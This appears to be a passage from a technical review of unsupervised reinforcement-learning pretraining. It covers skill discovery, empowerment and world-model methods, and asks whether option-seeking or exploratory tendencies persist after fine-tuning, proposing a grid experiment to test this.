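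Copying the critic made learning faster still, whereas Rajeswar and colleagues found that a pretrained critic lowered scores. The difference is probably due largely to how the skill was selected. For the best skill, the discriminator's reward was close to the task reward. If a skill earned its discriminator reward by running forwards and the task also rewards running forwards, the critic's old estimates are still roughly right. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about persistence, because the task itself rewards the behaviour that continues.

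Xiao and colleagues tested how much the choice of skill matters on the four quadruped tasks in URLB by comparing a randomly chosen skill with the one that seemed best over the first 4,000 steps of fine-tuning. Choosing the best skill raised the scores for standing, walking and running and slightly lowered the score for jumping, but overall the two approaches performed comparably. Much of the benefit of pretraining may therefore have come from something all the skills had in common, such as balance. The 100,000 steps of fine-tuning may also have been enough to turn one skill into another.

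### Keeping all the skills

Researchers can instead keep all the skills and train a controller to choose among them. In hierarchical experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues trained the controller on the task reward, with skill labels as its actions. In one task, the cheetah had to jump over hurdles, and the controller chose a skill every 10 steps. In another, the ant had to visit five points in a fixed order. The controller chose a skill every 100 steps and received a reward only when the ant reached each point. On both tasks the controller did better than several standard algorithms without skills and VIME, which uses an information-gain bonus. In a simpler navigation task with 25 possible goals, the reward rose with the number of skills.

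Freezing the skill network preserves the skills, so how much the agent explores depends on the controller. An untrained controller chooses skills more or less at random, so the ant might run in ten different directions over 1,000 steps. A trained controller may use only the two or three skills that earn reward. The other skills remain available if the task changes, so the agent can still explore, but having them does not by itself make it do so.

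Training a controller also takes time. In Xiao and colleagues' quadruped experiments, training a controller worked less well than fine-tuning a single skill. They attribute this to the limit of 100,000 steps.

In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) describe an agent that learns its skills and its task at the same time, without a separate pretraining phase. It learns the skills, called options, from an intrinsic reward for moving between parts of the game that few routes connect. A main network learns from the game score when to start an option and when to take a single action. This network appears to favour options at the edge of the agent's experience and single actions in familiar regions. The agent set a new state of the art on ten hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience.

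The program also trains the main network on the single actions taken while an option is running, so this network gradually learns to do useful things without calling the option. Use of the frozen policy declined similarly in Campos and colleagues' experiments. But the program's options continued to receive intrinsic reward, so we can't infer from this shift what happens when a bonus stops.

### What mutual information guarantees about later tasks

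*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses how well skills that maximise mutual information prepare an agent for an unknown task. It represents each policy by its state distribution, the share of time the policy spends in each state, with earlier steps counting for more. In an environment with three states, every distribution is a point in a triangle, and the distributions that the dynamics allow form a polygon. If the reward depends only on the state, the expected return is a weighted sum of these shares, so at least one corner of the polygon is optimal for any such reward.

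The skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward, but they do not include the best policy for every reward. Except in special cases, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, whereas the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 10 skills and up to 1,048,576 corners. Additional labels would only duplicate existing skills. An agent that only picks its best skill will therefore do worse than the best policy on many tasks.

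The guarantee applies to the average state distribution of all the skills, which an agent produces by drawing a skill at random for each episode. If ρ is the distribution at the start of a task and ρ* the distribution after adaptation, the cost of adapting is

regret(ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

Regret is the task return that the agent loses by not following the best policy. It is added to a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution, and for each reward function, the agent adapts to minimise the sum. The average of the skills is then the starting distribution with the lowest sum under the worst-case reward function.

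Fine-tuning a single skill has no such guarantee, because it gives up the starting point that the theorem supports, which is the average of the skills' state distributions. If 8 equally likely skills never visit the same states, the divergence of each from the average is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The divergence of one skill from another is infinite, because the skill the agent starts from never visits the other's states.

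If the dynamics allowed every possible state distribution, the adapted distribution ρ* that minimises the adaptation formula would be proportional to ρ(s) times e^r(s), where ρ is the starting distribution and r(s) is the task reward in state s. Two rooms with equal task rewards would keep their original ratio of visits, so the old variety would survive among states with the same reward. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, has no penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues also describe their adaptation step as idealised, since it changes the state distribution directly and ignores how an agent would collect data or update its weights.

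### METRA and distance between skills

DIAYN's reward does not depend on how far apart the skills are. Eight skills that stand still with slightly different knee angles can earn almost 2.08 nats per step, the maximum for any eight skills, as long as the discriminator can distinguish the angles. Standing still is much easier to learn than running in different directions, which is one reason such methods often produce static skills and did poorly in the original URLB results.

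Mutual information uses the KL divergence to compare the actual pairing of states and skills with a random pairing. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. METRA measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other.

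To make this practical, a network φ assigns each state a position in a space with only a few dimensions. States that are one step apart may be at most one unit apart in this space. A skill z is a direction in the same space, and the reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Adding up these rewards over an episode cancels the intermediate positions and leaves only the distance between the first and last positions in the direction z. Suppose z has length one and an episode lasts 200 steps. A robot that takes 5 steps to reach an unusual posture and then holds it can earn at most 5 in total, while one that travels steadily can earn up to 200. With DIAYN's reward and 8 labels, either could earn close to 416.

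METRA was the only method in the comparison that learned to move a simulated quadruped and a humanoid in various directions from camera images. Methods that rewarded only exploration mostly produced chaotic movements, because there are so many combinations of joint angles to try. When the skills were frozen and a controller was trained to use them, METRA had the best or nearly the best results among skill-discovery methods on five tasks.

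A single METRA skill may still contain little variety, because its reward favours travelling as far as possible in one direction. If an agent fine-tuned from such a skill kept running east past its target, that would be a leftover habit rather than a tendency to explore. Greater distance between skills also did not always help with fine-tuning. In the URLB experiments of Xiao and colleagues, METRA averaged 143 points to DIAYN's 18 on the robot arm, but 353 to DIAYN's 517 on the quadruped.

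Freezing a skill preserves its weights, but its behaviour can still change when the surroundings do. Jongchan Park and colleagues tested this in 2026 with METRA and their own method, GenDa. During pretraining, the robot started every episode in the same place. The researchers then froze the skills and trained controllers to reach random goals, either from the usual starting place or from random ones. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal.

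| Robot and input | METRA, usual start | METRA, random start | GenDa, usual start | GenDa, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, readings | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped, readings | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Humanoid, images | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Quadruped, images | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The input to METRA's policy includes the robot's absolute position, and the same skill produced different paths when the robot started somewhere else. GenDa reduces this problem by passing the state through an encoder that removes much of the information about location and background. If a pretrained behaviour disappears when the task begins in a new place, the experimenter should run the frozen policy there before concluding that fine-tuning erased the behaviour.

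*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses symmetry to make skills easier to reuse. Its networks are designed so that rotating both the robot's situation and its skill vector also rotates the robot's path. A skill learned in one direction can then work in others. The resulting agents covered more ground than agents trained with a strong distance-based method.

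### Exploring within a fixed set of weights

A DIAYN agent tries different skills only if something outside its policy changes its skill label. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* describes ULEE, a method that trains a single policy to search for a hidden goal over several episodes. The environments are small grids with four or six rooms and objects that can change when the agent moves or holds them. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. It also receives its previous action and reward, and a signal that marks the start of an episode.

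The agent stays in one environment for a series of episodes and keeps its memory between episodes. A typical pretraining goal is to get a certain number of each kind of object on the grid. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, and training maximises the discounted reward over the whole series. Searching in an early episode is therefore worthwhile if it lets the agent go straight to the goal in later ones.

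The program generates the goals itself. A separate policy searches for states that are hard for the agent to reach, and another network predicts how often the agent would fail after several episodes of practice. The program gives priority to goals with a predicted failure rate between 10 and 90 per cent, to avoid goals that are too easy or too hard.

After pretraining, the agent can explore without any change to its weights because each observation updates its memory, and its actions depend on that memory as well as on what it currently sees. If it found nothing in the left-hand room, it can try the right-hand room next. In pretraining, it learned a procedure for searching and for repeating whatever worked, which it can use from the first step of a new task.

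In new environments, ULEE agents reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as either random agents or DIAYN agents. The DIAYN agents had the same type of network and used each of their 10 skills for two episodes. Over 30 episodes without weight updates, ULEE's average reward rose steadily, up to threefold, while DIAYN could adapt only once, by switching to its best skill after trying them all. ULEE still failed on the hardest tasks, and in two of the three sets of environments it earned no reward on 60 per cent of the tasks.

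How the program defined goals in pretraining affected what the agents could do later. In another test with different room layouts, ULEE agents trained on object counts scored 0.75 on a task that required unlocking a door, compared with 0.01 for DIAYN agents whose discriminator received the same counts. In a large empty room, the same ULEE agents scored only 0.23. DIAYN agents whose discriminator received the agent's position and the grid layout scored 0.73 there, although their scores varied greatly between runs.

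ULEE's memory is also short relative to its series of 20 episodes. Its network can use at most the last 256 steps, which is the length of a single episode in which the agent doesn't find the goal. After a failed episode, the agent therefore soon begins to lose its record of where it has already looked. Successful episodes are shorter, so several can fit in memory at once. This makes it easier to repeat a success than to search systematically after many failures.

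ULEE's agent keeps exploring after the program stops setting goals, but the tests don't show whether it would do so where exploring earns nothing. The new tasks also have hidden goals, so the agent has to search to earn their reward. Pretraining may have taught it to stop exploring after a success, since going straight back to a known goal earns more. If a door to an empty, unvisited room opened after several successes, an agent that had learned only to search for goals should ignore it, while one with a drive towards novelty should sometimes go in.

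Fine-tuning could weaken this search procedure even as reward rises. ULEE agents kept their lead in reward throughout long fine-tuning, but in a fixed set of environments an agent could learn to recognise each one and remember where its goal is, instead of searching for it. Repeating the 20-episode test in new environments, with the fine-tuned weights frozen, would show whether the agent can still search.

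## Agents pretrained to keep their options open

An empowerment reward depends on how many different things an agent could do from where it is, not on what it does, so an agent can earn a high reward by moving to a well-connected spot and waiting there. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the measure is not designed to make agents explore. Agents pretrained this way might therefore keep a preference for places with many options.

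### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), treat the environment as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and it receives the message through its own sensors after the last one. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that can get through:

E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S′)

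Here Aⁿ is the sequence of actions, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is their mutual information when the agent starts in state s. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences.

If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay put. From an open cell, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

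If the agent in the corner chose its five actions equally often, it would stay where it is 60 per cent of the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. To get 1.58 bits, it has to make all three outcomes equally likely. Because the definition takes the maximum, empowerment does not depend on what the agent actually does. Each state's empowerment is fixed as long as the environment and the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

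Empowerment is easier to retain than novelty for two reasons. Its reward does not fade as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, so the behaviour should still be present when pretraining ends. A policy without memory can also learn the behaviour, because the best direction to move in depends on the current state, not on where the agent has already been.

An agent's sensors determine which options count. Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment on an unlimited grid, where an agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. The value rose to as much as 7.79 bits near a box the agent could push, because arriving at the same cell with the box in a different place counted as a different outcome. When they removed the box's position from the agent's sensors, the increase disappeared, although the agent could still push the box.

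### Why long horizons flatten the measure

In an empty room of 10 × 10 cells, looking further ahead at first increases the difference between the centre and a corner, and then removes it:

| Steps ahead | Cells reachable from the centre | Cells reachable from a corner | Difference in empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.74 bits |
| 5 | 59 | 21 | 1.49 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 0.64 bits |
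| 18 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With 18 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so the reward is the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent finds no meaningful differences between situations. But a short horizon leaves out everything further away. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, note that empowerment jumps when an object the agent can manipulate comes within the horizon.

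Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, avoid having to choose a horizon by adding up many of them:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

E₁ is one-step empowerment, E₂ is two-step empowerment, and so on up to about the length of an episode. The discount factor λ, set to 0.95, gives longer horizons less weight. In the 10 × 10 room, with horizons of up to 33 steps, the total is about 97 bits for the central cell and 87 for the corner. Horizons of 18 steps or more add the same amount to both, so the difference comes entirely from shorter horizons.

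Without discounting, the difference would be about 13 bits instead of 10. In this room, most of the repair therefore comes from combining horizons rather than from discounting the long ones. This may be why Schneider's group found that results depended strongly on the horizon when they used only one, but hardly at all on λ.

The measure can also become flat when an agent moves continuously instead of from cell to cell. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) measure how well the agent's later states identify which of several skills it is using. Without noise, two paths a millimetre apart are perfectly distinguishable, so any place from which the skills follow separate paths gets the same maximum value. The researchers add noise to the actions, which makes nearby paths overlap, so only places where the skills lead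 to clearly different futures get high values.

### Using influence and seeking more of it

Schneider and colleagues call a policy capacity-achieving if it maximizes the agent's influence from wherever the agent is. Under such a policy, an agent in the corner stays put, moves along one wall or moves along the other, each a third of the time. In an open cell, it chooses each of the five actions equally often. The agent wanders around the grid because the policy doesn't steer it towards cells with more options.

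A capacity-maximising policy treats the empowerment of each cell as a reward and moves to the cell where it is highest. It goes from the corner to the centre, then gains nothing by moving again. This is the only policy that seeks options, so it is the only one that could leave behind a tendency to seek them.

Schneider's group compared the capacity-achieving and capacity-maximising policies as starting points for later tasks. To train the capacity-achieving policy, they calculated its action probabilities for every cell and had a network imitate them. Both policies learned the tasks faster than agents starting from random weights, and the capacity-maximising policy learned fastest. In the theory of Eysenbach and colleagues, the average of an agent's skills is the best starting point in the worst case, which would seem to favour the capacity-achieving policy. But Schneider and colleagues consider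 it an open question whether that theory applies to policies without skill labels.

An agent that moves randomly can appear to prefer places with more options. In the long run, an agent with the capacity-achieving policy would occupy an open cell five-thirds as often as a corner, because more cells lead there. Time spent in option-rich places is therefore weak evidence of option-seeking unless the agent is compared with one that acts equally randomly.

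Some related rewards depend on what the agent actually does. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), by Ji, Lin and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of empowerment. Potential empowerment is the most influence an agent could have from a state, and effective empowerment is the influence a particular set of behaviours gives it there. Skill discovery increases effective empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward based on the agent's current policy, and notes that this reward may keep the agent in a small area where it can switch between many states.

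### Fine-tuning on every goal in a grid

Schneider and colleagues pretrained agents in a grid with the same five actions as the example above. They calculated the empowerment of every cell from the grid's rules and used it as the reward. During fine-tuning, only the goal cell gave a reward, and each episode lasted 32 steps.

The researchers used two versions of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. The second version subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, to make the updates less erratic. They also used an actor-critic algorithm. All the agents received only their location as input, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each possible goal. With five random seeds, this required 835 fine-tuning runs per algorithm, which implies 167 goal cells.

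The other two algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a deep Q-network (DQN), learned from images that showed the agent and the goal, which changed at random between episodes. PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. DQN has no separate policy and usually takes the action with the highest estimated value.

| Algorithm | Effect of empowerment pretraining, compared with no pretraining |
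|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Clearly faster learning |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Clearly faster learning |
| Actor-critic | Faster learning, but a smaller advantage |
| PPO | No clear improvement and no harm |
| DQN | Faster learning and better final results |

The size of the DQN effect is uncertain. The paper's text reports better final performance, but a figure caption calls the differences for both PPO and DQN "comparatively minor". REINFORCE agents also learned faster after pretraining in a version of the grid where they slipped sideways a fifth of the time.

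Schneider and colleagues suggest that pretraining steadies learning, and that it helps PPO less because PPO already steadies learning in other ways. However, the PPO agents also differed from the REINFORCE agents in their inputs, goals and amount of training. An experimenter would have to give all the algorithms the same task to find out whether the algorithm was the reason pretraining helped PPO less.

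For DQN, the copied values could have helped even if the agent had no preference for keeping its options open. Many cells gave a reward during pretraining, but only the goal gives one during the task, so the copied values probably start too high in most places. This could make the agent try one action after another, as at the junction with three side rooms. A DQN agent whose values start equally high everywhere would be a useful comparison. If it learned just as well, the benefit would have come from the high values rather than from knowing which cells have more options.

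The researchers measured only returns, so their results don't show whether the fine-tuned agents went straight to the goal or passed through well-connected cells on the way. They used a discount factor of 0.99, so arriving two steps later makes a single reward at the goal worth only 2 per cent less. A small detour could therefore survive a lot of training and barely affect the score.

The program also rewarded random actions in both phases to keep agents exploring. Some of the exploration during fine-tuning was therefore still rewarded and would not count as persistence.

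The existing REINFORCE and actor-critic runs could give a first indication of whether the tendency to keep options open persists, since each run had a single goal. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal where there are few options. If the tendency persists, pretrained agents should compare best with agents without pretraining when the goal is in a well-connected cell, and worst when it is in a corner. Averaging over all 167 goals hides any such pattern.

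### Why option-seeking often helps with the task

Places with many options are often good starting points for a task. In a 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a shorter average distance to the other cells. An agent that begins fine-tuning by going to such a cell is then close to most goals, and may find one in a few random steps. This alone could explain why pretrained agents learn faster in Schneider's grid, even if they stop seeking options as soon as they know where the goal is.

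Agents without pretraining may also pass through central cells because the shortest routes lead through them. More generally, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) argues that, under some assumptions, ordinary task training can favour keeping options open. So when a fine-tuned agent is in a well-connected place, it may have learned to go there from the task rather than from pretraining.

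The same problem arises in richer environments. Ji and colleagues trained agents to maximise empowerment in a fast version of the survival game Crafter. One policy moves the agent to a promising state, and a second policy then carries out a randomly chosen skill. The first policy's reward is an estimate of how much the agent can control from that state, based on how well the later states identify the skill. They measured control over the agent's inventory only, because control over its health would include skills for damaging it.

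Early in training, these agents made tools and built houses at night, when enemies appeared. But Crafter's score also rewards collecting materials and making tools. If an experimenter fine-tuned such an agent on that score and it kept collecting materials, the behaviour could come from either the pretraining reward or the score.

Garg and colleagues give the example of a key, which gives an agent more options because it opens the door to another room. They learn an estimate of empowerment from recorded data and use it to guide exploration during a later task. The agent still has an incentive to seek options during that task, so their results do not show what happens when the incentive ends.

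An agent can also change its environment in ways that give it more options, and those changes can remain after pretraining. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), agents in a world of blocks rearranged their surroundings in ways that suited their bodies and made the world more accessible to them. If the task began in the rearranged world, even an agent with new weights could score higher because of the changes. An experimenter should therefore restore the original world before fine-tuning.

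No published study appears to have measured directly whether option-seeking persists after the empowerment reward ends.

### A test with two routes

To test for persistence, an experimenter could build a grid in which two passages of equal length lead from the start to the goal. One is a plain corridor, where the agent can only go forwards, go backwards or stay put, so each cell has 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment. The other has a niche on each side of every cell, which raises empowerment to 2.32 bits. The niches contain no reward and lead nowhere.

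A passage with niches would be more suitable than a wide hall, which could contain many equally short paths. If the program rewards random actions, an agent could vary its path through the hall without arriving any later, and would have a reason to prefer the hall even without pretraining. The passage with niches and the plain corridor each have only one shortest path. A random step into a niche delays the agent by two steps, one in and one out, whereas bumping into a corridor wall delays it by only one. Random actions therefore give the agent a slight reason to choose the plain corridor.

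The experimenter would pretrain one group of agents on empowerment in this grid and start another group from random weights. Both groups would then train on the same goal, with the same reward for random actions, until their scores levelled off and matched. If the pretrained agents chose the passage with niches much more often than the others, pretraining would still be affecting their route.

When the two passages are equally long, the task gives the agents little reason to change their original choice. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with longer versions of the passage with niches. In a grid, routes between the same two cells always differ by an even number of steps, so the smallest increase is two. If the plain corridor takes 10 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the goal's discounted value at the start is 0.904 through the corridor, 0.886 by a 12-step route and 0.818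 by a 20-step route. The length at which most pretrained agents switch to the corridor would measure how much reward they give up to keep their options open. Agents without pretraining should switch at 12 steps. If they don't, the difference in reward is too small or the training is too short.

The experimenter would have to record the agents' paths and allow enough time for long detours. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar comparison of agents' moves with the shortest routes through grids, but each attempt in that study ends at one and a half times the shortest length. With a 10-step corridor, that limit would stop an agent after 15 steps, before it could finish the 20-step route.

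Pretrained agents might also keep using the passage with niches only because they found the goal that way first. The experimenter could reduce this problem by starting some training episodes a few steps inside each passage, so that all the agents learn where both lead. Another group of agents could receive a pretraining reward just for being in the plain corridor. If this group later preferred the corridor as strongly as the first group preferred the passage with niches, the agents would be returning to places that used to give a reward, whether or not those places had many options.

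As a final step after fine-tuning, the experimenter could distinguish a habit from a drive towards options by closing the niches in one passage and opening niches in the other. An agent with a habit would keep to its old route, while an agent with a drive would change passages. It could do so only if it could see the walls, and it would probably need pretraining in many different layouts. Schneider's REINFORCE agents received only their location, so they could have learned which cells had many options before a change, but not how to recognise such cells afterwards.

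## World models and data carried over without the exploring policy

Pretraining can raise task scores even when the exploring policy is discarded. In some experiments, researchers keep only the world model or the data from pretraining and train a new policy on the task reward. If the new agent outperforms one trained from scratch, the advantage comes from what the exploring policy found. The size of that advantage indicates how much pretraining can help without passing on a tendency to explore.

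### Information gain and disagreement

To build a good world model, an agent has to find experience from which the model can learn. Information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works:

I(s′; w | s, a) = H(s′ | s, a) − H(s′ | w, s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and w is the unknown rules of the environment. H(s′ | s, a) is the total uncertainty about the next state. H(s′ | w, s, a) is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the rules.

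Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch either 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time, and it considers these two rules equally likely. The chance that the hatch opens is 50 per cent, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. Knowing which rule is true would still leave 0.47 bits, so the robot can expect to gain 0.53 bits of information about the rule from one pull. After that pull, the expected gain from another is only 0.21 bits. If the robot already knows that a different lever works exactly half the time, the outcome of pulling it is as uncertain as the first pull of the first lever, but the robot learns nothing new about how the lever works.

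A neural network has too many possible weights for a program to calculate this exactly. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, approximate it with five small networks that all predict the next observation's features. The networks start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

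D(s, a) = Σ (μ_k − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here μ_k is the prediction of network k, μ̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of networks. Suppose the networks predict how far a drawer will slide, as a fraction of its full length. Predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.05. After the agent has opened the drawer many times, the predictions might be 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, with a variance of 0.00025.

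Disagreement also handles noise well. If a lamp is on (1) or off (0) at random, all five networks eventually predict 0.5 and the bonus disappears, whereas a bonus for squared prediction error would stay at 0.25. The approximation can still fail if all the networks make the same mistake, because the agent then gets no bonus for a situation from which it could learn a lot.

### How Plan2Explore works

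Sekar's group used disagreement to train an agent called Plan2Explore. It builds on Dreamer, an algorithm that trains an actor and a critic on sequences generated by a world model.

Pretraining starts with a few episodes of random actions. The program trains the world model and the five predictors on this data. The model then simulates what would happen under the exploring policy, starting from recorded states, and the policy learns to reach simulated states where the predictors' outputs differ. The policy then acts in the real environment, the program adds the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

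Because the policy learns from imagined futures, it can head for places that should be informative before visiting them. A version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded experience later averaged 259 points over eight tasks, compared with 644 for the full method.

When pretraining ends, the algorithm returns only the world model and the data. To start a task, the researchers supply a reward function, which the algorithm uses to label every recorded step with a reward. It trains a reward predictor on these labels and then trains a new actor and critic inside the world model. The new policy can attempt the task without further practice, or collect more data and continue learning.

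Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input. After 3.5 million steps of pretraining and no practice on the task, the new policies averaged 564 points. Dreamer agents that had received the task reward throughout averaged 695. When the world model was learned from random actions instead, the average was 342. Results varied widely between tasks. Plan2Explore scored 433 points to Dreamer's 337 at making a one-legged robot hop, but only 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a quadruped walk.

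In the test with eight tasks, agents had one million steps of pretraining and then 150,000 steps of practice on the task. Plan2Explore averaged 644, close to the 700 averaged by agents that trained on the task for all 1.15 million steps. Agents whose pretraining data came from random actions averaged 155. The quality of exploration therefore had a large effect on task scores, even though the exploring policy was not carried over.

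### Where a disposition could remain

A world model does not rate outcomes, so it cannot by itself make an agent seek novelty. Plan2Explore's predictors can still be used to measure disagreement, but this affects behaviour only if the agent is rewarded for it. With the old model and data, a new exploring policy could probably be trained quickly, but the training would again need an exploration bonus.

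The data can also affect the new policy's behaviour, because imagined sequences start from recorded states. The new policy therefore practises getting out of odd positions that only an exploring agent would have reached. It may handle those positions well without seeking them out.

The data can also make a new policy appear to seek novelty. The reward predictor has few examples from places the exploring policy rarely visited, so it may overestimate the reward there and draw the task policy to them. An experimenter can distinguish this from a drive towards novelty by checking the predicted reward for the places the agent visits. If the visits stop once the predictor has learned that there is no reward, they were caused by the prediction error and were not a remnant of pretraining.

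### Testing which parts to copy

Rajeswar and colleagues tested agents with world models on URLB, using camera images as input. They report scores as a percentage of what an agent reaches after two million frames of training on the task itself. With 100,000 frames of fine-tuning, pretraining on a disagreement bonus raised the score from 18 to 39 per cent for agents without a world model and from 28 to 77 per cent for agents with one.

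In these first experiments, the program also copied the pretrained actor and critic. Discarding the critic for every robot, and the actor for the robot arm, raised Plan2Explore's score from 77 to 83 per cent. Adding a planner, which simulates many action sequences before each step and favours those with the highest predicted return, then raised the score to 89 per cent. Replacing disagreement with a related bonus, which rewards observations that change the model's estimate of the current state, raised it to 94 per cent.

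Copying the world model helped more than copying any other part. To find out why the copied actor lowered the arm's score, the researchers made the rewarded area larger in one version of its task and smaller in another. The smaller the area, the more the copied actor lowered the score compared with a new actor. Watching the agents, they also saw that exploring policies often moved the arm far from its starting position, while random policies kept it closer to the start, where the target usually was.

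These observations support the view that exploratory behaviour carried over and hindered fine-tuning. But the researchers do not report how often the arm left the rewarded area after fine-tuning, so the behaviour may have delayed the first reward and then disappeared. With only 100,000 frames for fine-tuning, a delay alone could lower the final score.

The same group also extended pretraining to five million frames, using the method that discards the critic and, for the arm, the actor. Scores generally rose or held steady, but they dropped slightly late in pretraining for one bonus on the walker and another on the arm. In the original benchmark, longer pretraining often lowered the arm's score. Carrying over the old actor and critic may have caused that decline, although the new agents also used a different learning algorithm.

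The pretrained models were far from complete. A planner given a pretrained model and a reward predictor but no practice on the task did better than agents without pretraining, though it generally performed poorly. Across tasks, the more fine-tuning changed the model's predictions, the worse the planner did with the old model relative to the new one (a correlation of −0.62).

### When the old policy helps

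Discarding the exploring policy can also cost an agent something useful. Walker and colleagues pretrained agents on a prediction-error bonus in Crafter for 150 million steps, then fine-tuned them for one million steps on the task reward alone. They compared agents that plan with a learned model with agents that have no model:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Crafter score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
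| None | With model | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| With model | With model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| With model | Without model | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Without model | With model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Without model | Without model | 6.7 | 6.9 |

When researchers reset parts of the best agent, they found that its dynamics model and the policy that guides its planning contributed most to its score. They therefore suggest that methods like Plan2Explore, which pass on only the model, might do better by also passing on parts of the policy.

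This evidence comes from Crafter alone, where the task itself rewards variety. The Crafter score also favours agents that explore early in fine-tuning. It is based on how often the agent unlocks each of 22 achievements, counted over all training episodes:

score = exp(average of ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. Raising sᵢ from 0 to 1 per cent for a rare achievement adds as much to the average as raising it from 49 to 99 per cent for a common one. A few lucky discoveries at the start of fine-tuning can therefore raise the score, even if the agent soon stops exploring.

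This could explain an odd result in the table. Agents that had a model only during pretraining got twice the score of agents without pretraining, but a much lower final reward. They may have started with a wide range of behaviour and lost part of it, or kept unlocking rare achievements while neglecting common ones. Plotting the success rate of each achievement over time would show which happened.

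In RoboDesk, where a robot arm works at a desk, model-based pretraining made learning faster but did not improve final performance. In Meta-World, where the objects are new, it gave a small advantage for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. Resetting different parts of the agent in Meta-World made little difference, so these experiments don't show that the exploring policy is useful in general.

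Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, also copied an exploring policy, which they had trained on a simulated car for 500,000 steps using only a disagreement bonus. Without task training, the policy completed 76 per cent of test drives in the town where it had trained and 73 per cent in a new town. A drive counted as complete only if the car reached the end of the route without a collision or lane violation.

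The simulation's rules may explain why the car given the disagreement bonus drove so safely. Collisions and lane violations ended the episode, and the disagreement bonus was never negative, so a car that had an accident lost all the bonus it could still have earned. Cars given one of two other curiosity bonuses completed only 49 and 56 per cent of drives in the new town. The program had shifted those bonuses to average about zero, so those cars lost little when an episode ended early.

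The researchers then froze the world model and trained a task policy, starting from the exploring policy, for 10,000 steps, or less than 17 minutes of simulated driving. Cars trained to follow lanes completed 98 per cent of drives in the familiar town. The earlier failures may have been caused by curiosity, in which case this short training removed most of its visible effects, or they may simply have been poor driving. The researchers did not test a new policy with the same world model, which would have shown how much the old policy contributed.

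### Passing on only the data

Yarats and colleagues carried over only the exploration data, without the model or the policy. In their method, ExORL, the new policy learns entirely from a recording of one million exploratory steps, with task rewards added afterwards, and never acts in the environment during training.

With a two-legged walker, they compared this data with data from an agent that had learned to stand. Over four tasks, including standing, policies trained on the exploratory data did 106 per cent better on average. When only a quarter of the data was exploratory and the rest came from an agent trained on a different task, policies did nearly as well on the new task as with exploratory data alone.

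Whether the new policy also picks up exploratory behaviour depends on how it learns. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the recorded actions, so on exploratory data it should roughly recreate the exploring agent. It did badly on the tasks. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which seeks to maximise task return, did much better, and it usually performed better without an added penalty for straying from the recorded actions.

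An experimenter who discards the exploring policy can therefore accidentally bring back its behaviour if the new policy learns by imitation. Even the version with the penalty could keep some exploratory habits where the task reward is the same for every action.

### How much of the benefit needs the policy

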